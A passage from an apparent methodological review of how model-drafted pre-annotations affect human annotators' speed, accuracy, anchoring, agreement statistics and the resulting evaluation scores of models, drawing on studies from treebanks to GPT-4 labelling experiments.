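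This may be why incomplete drafts can still help. In *The DALPHI annotation framework & how its pre-annotations can improve annotator efficiency*, Greinacher and Horn (2018) asked 66 people with no annotation experience to mark people and organisations in German news articles. Two of the four blocks of text had simulated suggestions, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were correct, with the same mix of errors as a real model. The 10% suggestions made no significant difference. At 50%, the time per correct annotation fell from 8.2 seconds to about 6.5, and the share of correct annotations rose from 83.9% to 87.6%. The 90% suggestions also made the work feel less demanding, but no less monotonous.

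Results from clinical text are similar. Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias*, studied the use of dictionaries to draft disease and symptom labels in clinical trial announcements. The drafts saved a significant amount of time, according to *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* (Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues, 2021).

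In a larger comparison by Jonnagaddala and colleagues, two annotators marked names, dates, addresses and other identifying details in 2,100 Australian pathology reports, so that software could learn to remove them. Working independently, both annotated 700 reports from scratch and corrected a rule-based program's draft annotations for another 700. With the drafts, one annotator's time fell from 133 to 56 seconds per report, and the other's from 101 to 37. Including time spent resolving disagreements, the total fell from 55.2 hours to 27.75. These figures exclude the work of adapting the program to Australian names and places, which the researchers assumed was minimal.

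For the last 700 reports, one annotator worked from scratch and the other reviewed the result, which took 37.4 hours. The researchers recommend this arrangement because its labels were closest to the gold labels, with an average F-score of 0.978, compared with 0.971 for correcting drafts and 0.966 for independent work from scratch. The F-score combines the share of an annotator's marks that are correct with the share of the correct marks that the annotator found.

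These scores are a weak reason to prefer reviewing. The gold labels came from the two annotators' own labels, and in the reviewing arrangement they matched the reviewer's version almost exactly (0.9999), which raised the average. The first annotator's scores, which are more informative, were 0.956 and 0.946 in the two batches labelled from scratch and 0.949 when correcting drafts. The drafts therefore did no visible harm, although any error that both annotators left in place would also be in the gold labels and so would not lower the scores.

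Drafts of more complicated information have done worse. In *Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling*, Hochheiser, Ning and colleagues (2016) asked a drug expert and three students to record which drugs interact, and how. Without drafts, they scored between 0.74 and 0.80. With drafts of the drug names alone, they scored between 0.62 and 0.83. When they also had drafts of the interactions, from a system that itself scored only 0.41, their scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.59. But everyone completed the rounds in the same order, and scores were only 0.53 to 0.70 in a final round without drafts, so tiredness or harder texts could explain part of the fall.

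### Semantic frames and sentence structure

In more demanding linguistic work, checking a suggested label can take as much thought as producing one. *Assessing the benefits of partial automatic pre-labeling for frame-semantic annotation* (Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Sporleder, 2009) studied the labelling of frames, which describe typical situations and the roles in them. The word "collaborated", for example, evokes a frame with partners and an undertaking. An annotator chooses the frame from a menu and then links each role to the part of the sentence that fills it.

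Six annotators labelled 360 sentences containing one of six verbs, such as "look" and "follow". Each annotator labelled a third of the sentences without drafts, a third with frames suggested by an automatic system, and a third with much better drafts that the researchers had made by inserting errors into the gold labels. The averages across the six annotators were:

| Draft | F-score of the draft | F-score of the finished frames | Minutes per batch |
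|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.874 | 108 |
| Automatic system | 0.667 | 0.891 | 105 |
| Gold labels with errors inserted | 0.910 | 0.922 | 95 |

All six annotators chose frames more accurately with the best drafts than without any, and the drafts had a statistically significant effect on quality but not on time. A draft saved the annotator only a menu choice, and the annotator still had to consider whether the frame fitted. The drafts also covered only frames, so the times in all three conditions include linking the roles by hand. Practice added further noise to the times, since five of the six annotators were slowest on their first batch. One took 170 minutes over a first batch with the best drafts but 105 minutes over each of the others.

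The improvement in quality might also be smaller with a real system of the same accuracy, because the best drafts were copies of the answer key with mistakes added. Where two frames were both defensible, the draft usually contained the one in the key.

*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* reports a better-controlled experiment on an equally difficult task, marking the grammatical structure of Czech sentences. For every word, the annotator picks the word it depends on and labels the relation, for example as subject or object. Four annotators worked in two fixed pairs on eight texts of 1,250 words. On each text, one pair corrected a parser's draft while the other worked from scratch. The pairs swapped roles from text to text, so everyone did both kinds of work under the same conditions, and nobody saw the same text twice.

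Without other aids, annotators got both the link and its label right for 95.0% of words when correcting drafts and 94.5% when working from scratch. Each figure has a standard deviation of about half a point, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The parser had scored about 91% on similar sentences. Drafts also increased agreement within pairs of annotators. Where both chose the same link, their kappa for its label was 0.99 with drafts and 0.96 without.

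The researchers' estimate that work from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as work from drafts seems to be an average of the individual annotators' ratios. Comparing everyone's total minutes gives a ratio of about 1.4. The figures differ because the fastest annotator gained the most from drafts, finishing one text in 50 minutes compared with 160 for a similar text from scratch, while the slower annotators gained much less and sometimes lost time. The 1.4 ratio is the better guide for estimating a wage bill. The researchers expected to save about 2,000 hours on each pass through two million words, but that estimate compares unaided work from scratch with work that used drafts plus two other aids, automatic error checks and an existing analysis of each sentence's meaning.

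### Ambiguous video

In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) tested pre-annotation on a task with much vaguer answers than Czech grammar, which has detailed rules for deciding which analysis is right. Eighteen volunteers divided videos into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal (criminal, accidental or catastrophic). Each volunteer labelled five videos with a model's draft and five without, and half of the volunteers started with the drafts. This gave 180 sessions, with six people labelling each of the 30 videos.

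With drafts, the average time per video fell from 190 to 146 seconds (23%), and 72% of the volunteers were faster. Agreement between volunteers rose from 0.62 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 means identical segments and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Agreement with a consensus of all six people was about the same with drafts (0.64) as without (0.63).

Gutiérrez and colleagues took this last result as evidence that the drafts had not distorted anyone's judgment. But three of the six people behind each consensus had seen the draft. If the draft biased those three in the same way, it would have biased the consensus too, and they would still appear to agree with it. A better test would compare their annotations with a consensus of only the three who had worked from scratch.

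Another of their measures has a similar problem. They scored how alike the images within each segment were, using an image model from the same family as the one that made the drafts. The score rose from 0.28 to 0.41 with drafts, but we would expect this if people had simply kept the model's boundaries. In a later, more careful paper on the same experiment, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo call the experiment a pilot study and conclude only that they did not see a large overall shift away from the consensus.

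Suggested labels do not always speed up subjective annotation. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators were no faster when they could see GPT-4's labels.

### Why the results differ

Much of the variation in accuracy depends on whether the drafts are more accurate than the annotator. Fort and Sagot's best drafts, at 96.4% accuracy, were better than the weaker annotator working alone but worse than the stronger one, and only the weaker annotator improved. The best frame drafts were likewise more accurate than the average annotator. Annotators copying drafts at random would explain these improvements, but not the Penn Treebank result, where the corrected tags were more accurate than both the drafts and the hand tagging. Those annotators must have kept correct tags more often than wrong ones.

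The time saved depends heavily on how hard corrections are to make. When the Penn Treebank's annotators moved on to marking phrases with brackets, they could delete a pair of brackets with the mouse much faster than they could add one. Marcus and colleagues therefore left certain brackets in the drafts, even though annotators would have to delete many of them. They also found that annotators corrected 375 to 475 words per hour with the full version of the drafts, and 100 to 200 more per hour when the drafts contained less detail.

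The same reasoning applies to marking names. If removing a wrong mark takes 2 seconds and adding a missing one takes 10, a model can make up to five extra wrong marks for each additional name it finds before the drafts become slower to correct. Rehbein and colleagues describe how Ganchev and colleagues did this for gene names. They tuned a tagger to miss as few names as possible and asked annotators to reject the false ones, which was noticeably faster than working by hand. But an annotator who is not paying attention will leave the extra marks in.

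Training affects both speed and how much the drafts influence annotators. Fort and Sagot report that Dandapat and colleagues, working on Hindi and Bangla, found that drafts influenced untrained annotators more than trained ones. If everyone starts without drafts, the effect of practice can also be mistaken for a benefit of the drafts. In *tagtog* (Cejuela, McQuilton and colleagues, 2014), two curators marked gene names 1.6 and 1.9 times faster with drafts, but both had first labelled 20 articles by hand in the same program. The researchers acknowledge that familiarity with the program might account for the gain. A difference in software can be mistaken for a benefit of drafts too. In *The Impact of Automatic Pre-annotation in Clinical Note Data Element Extraction*, annotators scored 0.896 with drafts and 0.820 without, but they used a different program for each.

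If the same person labels the same text with and without pre-annotations, the text is equally difficult both times, but the person may remember it the second time. When the pre-annotated version comes second, memory makes the pre-annotations seem more helpful than they are. Swapping texts between pairs of annotators, as in the Czech experiment, avoids this problem.

The way the gold labels are made can also decide which method scores higher. Suppose a draft contains 10 errors in 100 labels, and an expert makes the gold labels by correcting that draft but misses 4 of the errors. An annotator who corrects the same draft and misses the same 4 will score 100%. One who works from scratch and gets every label right will score 96%. The comparison would favour pre-annotation because the draft misled the expert too.

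Each text in the Czech experiment had four versions, two of which annotators made from scratch. The people who wrote the annotation rules settled every disagreement among the four, so they could miss a parser error only if both annotators working from scratch had made the same mistake. A project that wants to know whether pre-annotations harm its labels needs a similar safeguard, and the simplest is a test set labeled by people who haven't seen the pre-annotations.

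## Which wrong suggestions annotators let through

Annotators who check a model's drafts catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 crowdworkers checked ten tables, each with a suggested value for a particular year and category of emissions. The researchers had actually written the "AI" values themselves, including mistakes modelled on those that language models had made with similar tables. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those had a wrong value:

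| Planted error | Share of annotators who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Value that broke the annotation rules | 31% |

An annotator can catch a wrong digit just by comparing two numbers. Catching a value from the wrong cell takes a little more care, because the annotator has to check the row and column headings. A value that breaks the rules can match the table exactly, so the annotator has to check it against the rules. These required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes of CO₂. The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, but 69% of annotators still accepted the value that broke them.

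For another table, from BlackBerry, the suggested value was correct, but annotators could recognise this only if they knew two different ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% got it right, although anyone who accepted every suggestion would have, so it does not follow that 69% simply trusted the AI. Many annotators apparently examined the tables but did not know enough to judge them.

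The percentages are also less general than they look. The researchers planted four types of error in four tables (counting wrong year and wrong category as separate types), so each type seems to have been tested in only one table. Because every annotator saw suggestions, we also cannot tell how many would have chosen the same wrong value without one.

### Confirming a plausible label

Even an attentive annotator can confirm a wrong label if several labels seem acceptable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, studied this problem in ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes used to train and test image recognition. ImageNet's creators searched the web for the name of a class, such as "whippet", and asked annotators to select the images that contained a whippet from a grid of the results. The search term was therefore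 a suggested label, and the annotators did not know what the other 999 classes were.

Tsipras and colleagues asked new annotators the same kind of question about 10,000 of the images, but with about 14 possible labels per image, each shown on its own. For nearly 40% of the images, annotators confirmed some other label at least as often as the one in ImageNet. Suppose 80% of annotators confirm "Scotch terrier" for a photograph and 80% also confirm "toy terrier". Either label would pass the check, so the label in the dataset depends on which breed someone searched for.

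The 40% is not an error rate, because more than a fifth of the images contained objects from at least two classes, so both labels could be true, and some classes overlap, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle". But annotators often confirmed several labels, sometimes as many as ten, even when they saw only one object. They selected far fewer when the researchers showed them the most popular labels together and asked for one label per object. The weakness of dependent verification is that a yes-or-no question about a single label only tests whether that label is defensible.

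*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes a later attempt to improve ImageNet's labels, in which five people judged up to eight candidate labels for each image. To save work, the researchers kept the original label without a new check whenever all their models agreed with it. This cut the number of images to review from 50,000 to 24,889, but a wrong label would survive if every model had learned the same mistake.

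### Items the model left out

When a model fails to mark something, the annotator has nothing to accept or reject. Suppose a model marks 45 names in a 1,000-word article, gets 3 of them wrong and misses 5 other names. An annotator can find the 3 wrong marks by checking the 45, but has to read the rest of the article to find the 5 missed names. The undercorrection rate counts only wrong suggestions, so it leaves out these omissions, as would a log of accepted and rejected marks.

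*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) found that people search less when a text already has marks on it. Eighteen medical students and graduates annotated hospital notes by finding each medical concept and linking it to one of more than 400,000 terms. In one part of the study, some of them received notes in which software had already marked about 76% of the concepts, which left roughly 108 of 449 to find. These annotators added fewer marks of their own than people who started with unmarked notes, although they said in a survey afterwards that they had been thorough. They corrected wrong labels but were slightly reluctant to remove marks from phrases that should not have had any.

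Each condition had only three to five people, so this is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. An earlier part of the study suggests that the problem was the marks rather than automated help in general. In that part, the software offered ten possible terms for a phrase only after an annotator had highlighted it. People with these lists made an average of 375 annotations, and people without them made 337. The lists made labelling faster without indicating where to look, which may have left annotators with more energy for finding concepts.

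The lists could still mislead people when the correct term was missing. For one group, the researchers removed the correct term from a quarter of the lists for less obvious phrases. When the software could not handle a phrase anyway, these annotators searched beyond the list 82% of the time and were about as accurate as people without lists. But when the missing term was one that the software would normally have found, they searched only 73% of the time. They found and correctly labelled 53% of these concepts, compared with 76% in the other two groups, one of which had no lists. A typical mistake was accepting "ultrasonography" for "echo" instead of searching for "echocardiogram".

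These annotators had learned fairly well where the software was weak, but they let its errors through where it was usually reliable. The comparison with people who had no lists also shows how many errors the display itself caused, which the emissions experiment did not measure.

Later checks can miss omissions too. *Annotation Errors and NER* (2024) describes three methods for finding mistakes in OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated text: examining rare types of name, applying rules based on the annotation guidelines, and looking through the most frequent combinations of name and label. None of them could find names that the original annotators had overlooked.

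### Effort, first impressions and bonuses

Beck and colleagues also tested whether the way a project sets up the work affects how many errors get through. They varied three things independently, which gave eight groups:

- Half of the annotators had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The others only had to mark it as incorrect.
- The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the annotators and all wrong for the rest.
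- Half could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 payment, if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

Annotators who had to enter a value rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for annotators' characteristics and time spent. The labels did not get worse, though a reader would probably conclude that they did from the abstract's accurate but partial summary, which says that the requirement "increased the tendency to accept incorrect suggestions".

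Beck's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), gives the coefficients from an earlier version of the analysis. Averaged over the other conditions, they imply that the requirement raised the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by about 24% and lowered the odds of rejecting a correct one by about 28%. One possible reason is that annotators who suspect an error but cannot find a better value leave the suggestion alone, whether or not it is wrong.

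Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on the share of suggestions that are wrong. Suppose it raises undercorrection by 3 percentage points and lowers overcorrection by 4. With four wrong suggestions in seven, as in the experiment, the two effects cancel out. If only 10% of suggestions are wrong, accuracy rises by 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 3 = 3.3 points. The real benefit might be smaller, because most of the overcorrection in the experiment seems to have come from the BlackBerry table. The requirement is more of a problem when a review is meant to find errors. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of annotators could flag errors and another could correct them.

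The first three suggestions did not meaningfully change how annotators treated the other seven. Perhaps people already had firm opinions about AI or judged each table afresh. Annotators who did not notice the early errors also had no reason to become more suspicious. But ten tables is a short task, and first impressions may matter in other tasks. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors.

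The bonus did not improve accuracy either, which is some evidence against the idea that annotators, unlike people guessing at facts they do not know, only need a reason to look again. But it was a weak test, because the bonus was small and nine in ten annotators could not win it. Paying people to try harder would also do little about errors they lacked the knowledge to recognise.

One sign that effort matters is that the fastest quarter of annotators in the dissertation's analysis accepted the most wrong suggestions. The odds of accepting one were 42% to 48% lower in the other three quarters, with little difference among those three. Carelessness may make people both fast and inaccurate, so forcing them to slow down might not help. It would still be reasonable to check the fastest annotators' work first for undercorrection.

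### Errors that outlast the suggestions

Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after its suggestions are removed, in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants judged from pictures of dark and light cells whether a patient had an invented disease. For half of them, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark and negative if most were light. The rule was reversed for the others. The supposed AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly, but it was always wrong about samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

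In the second of their three experiments, 100 people had the AI's labels during the first phase and 99 did not. Then both groups worked without labels. Their error rates on the 40/60 samples were:

| | AI labels in first phase | No AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 35% | 6% |
| Second phase, no labels for anyone | 18% | 5% |

In the simple copying model, the first row gives a copying rate of (0.35 − 0.06)/(1 − 0.06), or about 0.31. Following the AI was unwise here, because people working alone were right on about 94% of these samples, whereas the AI was right on only 83% overall.

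In the third experiment, the two groups swapped conditions halfway through. Those who started with the AI made errors on 37% of the 40/60 samples while they had its labels and on 33% after the labels were removed. Those who started alone saw their error rate rise from 7% to 37% once the labels appeared, so practice without the AI had not protected them. About 81% of the participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

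People who had used the AI had probably learned part of its pattern. Vicente and Matute included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer and had never carried an AI label. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 2.9 of 5 such samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for those who had not. Some of the lasting errors could also come from people taking time to start concentrating again, but poor concentration would not by itself push answers in one direction.

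Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found the same persistence in a new experiment. After the AI's labels disappeared, people who had used them made errors on 24% of the critical samples, compared with 6% for people who had never had them. A group that had read a warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes made errors on 15%, which was not significantly different from the unassisted group. The warning made little difference while the labels were on the screen, with error rates of 32% with it and 35% without it. Two other experiments in the paper did find fewer errors among people who received information about AI mistakes, so it is not clear how much a warning can help.

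These tasks were short and artificial, and the second phase followed immediately after the first, so we do not know whether the errors would last for days. However, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI become more biased in several kinds of task. A project that needs blind labels for comparison should therefore preferably get them from people who have not worked with the model's drafts, since hiding the drafts from annotators who have may not be enough.

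### Attitudes and expertise

A week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the annotators had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. In the dissertation's analysis, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 38% higher for annotators at or above the median attitude score than for those below it. The sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, but this reduced their accuracy less because most of the suggestions that counted were wrong. Scepticism might not be an advantage with a model that is right 95% of the time.

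Beck and colleagues call attitudes the "strongest predictor" of performance in their abstract and rank them above demographic factors. The dissertation's coefficients do not support this. For undercorrection, the gap between the fastest quarter of annotators and the rest was nearly twice the gap between the two attitude groups, and the largest difference between ethnic groups was more than twice that gap. The later analysis uses four attitude groups instead of two, which could make the effect of attitudes look somewhat bigger. Still, people running an annotation project would learn at least as much from its timing records as from a questionnaire.

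Vicente and Matute also found that people who trusted medical AI more tended to follow its errors, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.49 in five of their six experiments. They asked about trust after the task, though, so some people may have reported more trust because they had followed the AI. The emissions study is better evidence on this point because its participants answered the survey before the task.

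Expertise should help with errors like the rule-breaking emissions value, which most crowdworkers did not recognise. It seems to give less protection against over-relying on suggestions. Levy and colleagues found no link between how well their annotators had done the task and how much they over-trusted the software or neglected to add marks, although with a sample of 18 they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Adam and colleagues on responses to mental health emergencies, in which biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and non-experts.

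Suggestions may harm the best annotators most. Levy and colleagues cite a study in which a decision aid helped weaker radiologists but made the best ones worse. In Fort and Sagot's study, the less accurate pre-annotations hurt only the stronger annotator.

Training can teach people to recognise a wrong label when they stop to consider it, which may explain why pre-annotations had less influence on Dandapat and colleagues' trained annotators. But it may not make them stop to consider each label or look for what the model missed. Specialists are therefore probably most useful for checking suggestions that require specialist knowledge to judge. To catch omissions, a project has more reason to give some annotators the unmarked text, whatever their expertise.

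## Reading agreement and model scores when annotators saw the same suggestions

Projects commonly report inter-annotator agreement as a sign of quality. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), a paper on finding errors in labelled datasets, gives the usual interpretation that high agreement between independent annotators indicates good annotation. But annotators who corrected the same draft are not independent, and a simple calculation shows how far this can raise their agreement.

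### How copying raises agreement

Suppose two annotators see the same suggestion, and each copies it with probability λ and otherwise judges as if blind. In a share λ² of cases both copy, and then they always agree. In a share 2λ(1 − λ), one copies and the other judges alone, and they agree if the blind label happens to match the suggestion, which has probability q. In the remaining (1 − λ)², both judge alone and agree with probability A, like any two blind annotators. Altogether, they agree with probability

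λ² + 2λ(1 − λ)q + (1 − λ)²A.

Take a yes-or-no task in which both answers are equally common. The two annotators and the model are each right 81.6% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.816² + 0.184² = 0.70, so A and q are both 0.70. If the annotators copy half the time, their agreement is

0.25 + 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.775.

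Chance agreement is still 0.5, because yes and no are still equally common, so kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.55. Accuracy does not change, because half of the labels now come from the model and half from the annotator, and both are right 81.6% of the time.

With a weaker model, kappa can rise while accuracy falls. The table compares the 81.6% model with one that is right only 60% of the time:

| Copying rate λ | Kappa, 81.6% model | Accuracy of labels | Kappa, 60% model | Accuracy of labels |
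|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 81.6% | 0.40 | 81.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 81.6% | 0.34 | 77.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 81.6% | 0.41 | 70.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 81.6% | 0.70 | 64.3% |

In the bottom row, the weak model's annotators reach a kappa of 0.70, which many projects would be pleased with, even though more than a third of their labels are wrong. In the second row, anchoring lowers agreement instead, because people copy a poor model only occasionally and the copied labels often clash with a colleague's independent ones. Berzak and colleagues also warn that anchoring can cause spurious disagreement, so a fall in kappa does not prove that annotators ignored the drafts.

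The formula still works if some items are harder than others, provided people copy at the same rate on all of them, which they probably don't. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on ten texts that language models labelled consistently, but only 60% of the time on ten texts that divided the models. Suppose a project has equal numbers of these easy and hard texts, and q equals A for each kind. If annotators copied half the time on every text, overall agreement would rise from 0.765 to 0.82. If they copied 20% of the time on the easy texts and 80% on the hard ones, it would rise to 0.89, mostly because agreement on the hard texts, whose labels are least certain, would rise from 0.60 to 0.86.

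Copying also raises the model's score if the project tests it on these labels. The model matches the annotator's label whenever the annotator copied its suggestion, and with probability q otherwise, so its score is λ + (1 − λ)q. With λ = 0.5, the 81.6% model scores 85%. It would score 70% against one person's blind labels, because that person's mistakes would count against it. The 60% model scores 78% on assisted labels and 56% on blind ones. Both models therefore score above their true accuracy on assisted labels and below it on a single annotator's blind labels.

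Taking a majority vote over several labels per item may not help when the annotators saw the same suggestion. Suppose the 60% model got an item wrong, and each annotator working blind would get it wrong with probability 0.184. A majority of five blind annotators is then wrong about 5% of the time. If all five see the wrong suggestion and copy it half the time, each is wrong with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.184 = 0.59, and the majority is wrong 67% of the time. Once the copying rate passes about 0.39, each annotator is more likely than not to give the wrong answer, and adding voters makes the result worse.

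### GPT-4 tested on labels it had influenced

In their experiment with conversation excerpts, Schroeder and colleagues used a majority vote to decide labels. Annotators could choose any of 20 labels for each excerpt, or none, and a label counted if at least three of five annotators chose it. The preprint, which is the source of the figures below, reports 410 annotators, but the conference abstract reports 350. The lower number fits the design exactly, since seven groups each labeled 200 excerpts five times, making 7,000 annotations, or 20 for each of 350 people. The higher number may include people who took over unfinished work.

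Five of the seven groups labelled the New York excerpts. One had no suggestions, three saw GPT-4's labels in different formats, and one saw Llama 3.1's labels as plain text. The other two groups labelled excerpts from conversations in Boston, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without.

People without suggestions spent 54 seconds on a New York excerpt. Those given GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 seconds when the labels were already highlighted on the form and 78 or 79 seconds when the labels appeared as text. Those given Llama's suggestions spent 91 seconds. In the Boston groups, the time rose from 72 seconds without suggestions to 84 seconds with them. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions for each excerpt, which may explain the extra time.

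To measure how far people followed GPT-4, Schroeder and colleagues calculated the share of its suggested labels that the annotators also chose. They repeated this with stricter voting rules:

| Votes needed for a label | No suggestions shown | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Requiring a unanimous vote did not remove GPT-4's influence. The labels it suggested were almost five times as likely to win all five votes when annotators saw them highlighted as when they did not.

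The researchers then used the majority's labels as an answer key for GPT-4. GPT-4's labels were the same in both tests, but its average F-score across the 20 labels was 0.47 against the key from blind annotators and 0.79 against the key from annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. The increase tended to be larger for labels on which the blind annotators and GPT-4 had disagreed more. GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for "Health Education & Support", but was 0.81 with both keys for "Discussion of post-pandemic future".

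The score of 0.47 is not necessarily correct. The blind annotators were crowdworkers, and a preliminary exercise had found only low to medium agreement between them. GPT-4 also applied more labels, about 460 across the 200 excerpts, while a majority of blind annotators agreed on only about 330. Even if all 330 had matched GPT-4's suggestions, they would have covered only about 73% of its labels. With 20 boxes to consider, the blind annotators may have overlooked labels they would have accepted if someone had pointed them out, and in those cases the suggestions improved the answer key. Scoring a second group of blind annotators against the first would help show how much of the gap comes from noise in the blind labels.

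But some of the change is hard to see as a correction. With text suggestions, the motive "Basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19, although GPT-4 had suggested it for only 12, so copying alone can't explain the increase. Perhaps seeing the label suggested a few times reminded annotators that it was available, or broadened their idea of what it covered. It had been the rarest of the three personal motives in the codebook, and with suggestions it tied for second.

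The annotators gave no sign that anything was wrong. Those with suggestions for the New York excerpts felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They did no worse on simple test questions, where 11.6% of answers across all groups were wrong. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not noticeably change how helpful they found them.

GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other more than either agreed with the blind annotators. Llama's F-score was 0.62 when measured against GPT-4's labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* treats agreement between models as evidence for using them as annotators, but models can agree because they share tendencies, just as two people can agree because they started from the same suggested labels.

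### Three answer keys for the same sentences

GPT-4's two scores came from two different crowds of untrained workers. Berzak and colleagues studied the same problem with a small team of trained annotators and two programs, which also let them test whether anchoring changes which program scores higher. Their five annotators were students, mostly linguistics majors, who had trained for two months and then spent five months analysing sentences written by learners of English.

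For 360 such sentences, the team made three answer keys. One person analysed a sentence from scratch and a second person corrected that analysis. A third person corrected a draft from the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected a draft from another parser called RBG. The researchers assigned these roles at random for each sentence. They then scored both parsers against each key, counting a word as correct if the parser had linked it to the right word and labelled the relation correctly:

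| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected from a person's analysis | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's draft | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's draft | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers score equally well on the first key. On each of the other two, the parser that supplied the draft scores about 4 points higher. Anyone using such a key to choose between parsers would probably pick the one that helped make it.

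Each parser also scored 2 to 3 points higher on the key drafted by the other parser than on the human one. Both parsers were trained on the same annotated sentences and made many of the same choices, so when annotators left one parser's choices in place, they also raised the other's score. A project therefore cannot avoid inflated scores just by drafting with one model and testing a different one.

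The keys corrected from parsers' drafts were also somewhat worse. Wherever the keys differed, the fifth annotator ranked the alternatives without knowing where they came from. When the keys disagreed about which word a given word depends on, judges preferred the human key to the one corrected from Turbo's draft in 64% of cases, and to the one corrected from RBG's in 61%. This preference rose to 78% to 79% when an annotator had approved a link that only one of the parsers proposed. When both parsers had proposed the same link and the human key had a different one, the preference was only 58%, and judges were almost evenly split on relation labels.

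When both parsers disagree with the human key, the key is often no better than the parsers' answer, so some of the apparent inflation in a parser's score on a rival's key may come from correcting human mistakes. The extra points that a parser gains only on its own key are harder to justify. The quality comparison favours the human key in one respect, because two people worked on each of its sentences and only one worked on each sentence in the other keys.

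In a separate experiment, Berzak and colleagues measured agreement between people who had not seen any parser's output. Two annotators analysed 300 newspaper sentences from scratch. They gave the same part-of-speech tag to 94.8% of words and agreed on both the link and the relation for 88.3%. Two more annotators then each reviewed one of the analyses, and agreement rose to 95.7% and 90.3%. This increase is more convincing than one after a shared draft, because each reviewer worked from a different person's analysis and removed mistakes independently.

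If two annotators make their mistakes on different words, agreement of 95.7% means that each is wrong on only about 2.2% of words, so each could be almost 98% accurate. Agreement at that level therefore doesn't show that people are less accurate than automatic taggers, which had already scored more than 97% on similar sentences from the Penn Treebank. The taggers' scores may also be too high, since people produced the treebank's tags by correcting a tagger's output.

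### Experts with suggestions

Domain experts can be anchored too, at least when the categories are open to interpretation. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four specialists in international policy to analyse interviews about AI policy in India. In the first stage, the experts read four interviews and listed the topics in them. Two saw a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and two did not.

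The pair without suggestions ended up with a joint list of 27 topics, and the pair with suggestions with 12. These totals exaggerate the difference because only the assisted pair shortened its combined list. The unassisted experts had individually found 14 and 21 topics, 8 of them in common, and they kept all 27 different ones. The assisted experts had found 14 and 12, with 6 in common, and they reduced these 20 topics to 12. It is fairer to compare the individual lists, which averaged 17.5 topics without suggestions and 13 with them. With two people in each group, even that difference could reflect personal style.

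The assisted experts mostly merged or deleted GPT-4's topics and rarely added their own. Five of the 20 topics in the final list, which all four experts agreed on, did not appear in GPT-4's list in any form. One was "Policing & Surveillance", which the experts insisted on keeping. These five topics were fairly rare, covering between 2% and 16% of the first set of interviews. A project that only corrected the model's list could easily have missed them without any sign of disagreement between its annotators.

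In the second stage, the experts assigned the 20 topics to paragraphs of four other interviews. Each expert labeled one interview with GPT-4's assignments on the screen and a different one without them, so every interview had one assisted and one blind version. The average kappa between expert and model was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. Measured against the experts' labels, GPT-4's precision rose from 44% to 71% and its recall from 58% to 80%.

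Choi and colleagues report a tiny p-value for the change in kappa, but their test treats 176 paragraphs as independent when they came from only four people. The stronger evidence is that agreement with the model was higher in the assisted version of all four interviews. The difference varied widely, from 0.37 without suggestions and 0.84 with them for one interview to 0.60 and 0.69 for another. Unlike Schroeder's crowdworkers, the experts also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words per minute instead of 96 (excluding one expert who was repeatedly interrupted).

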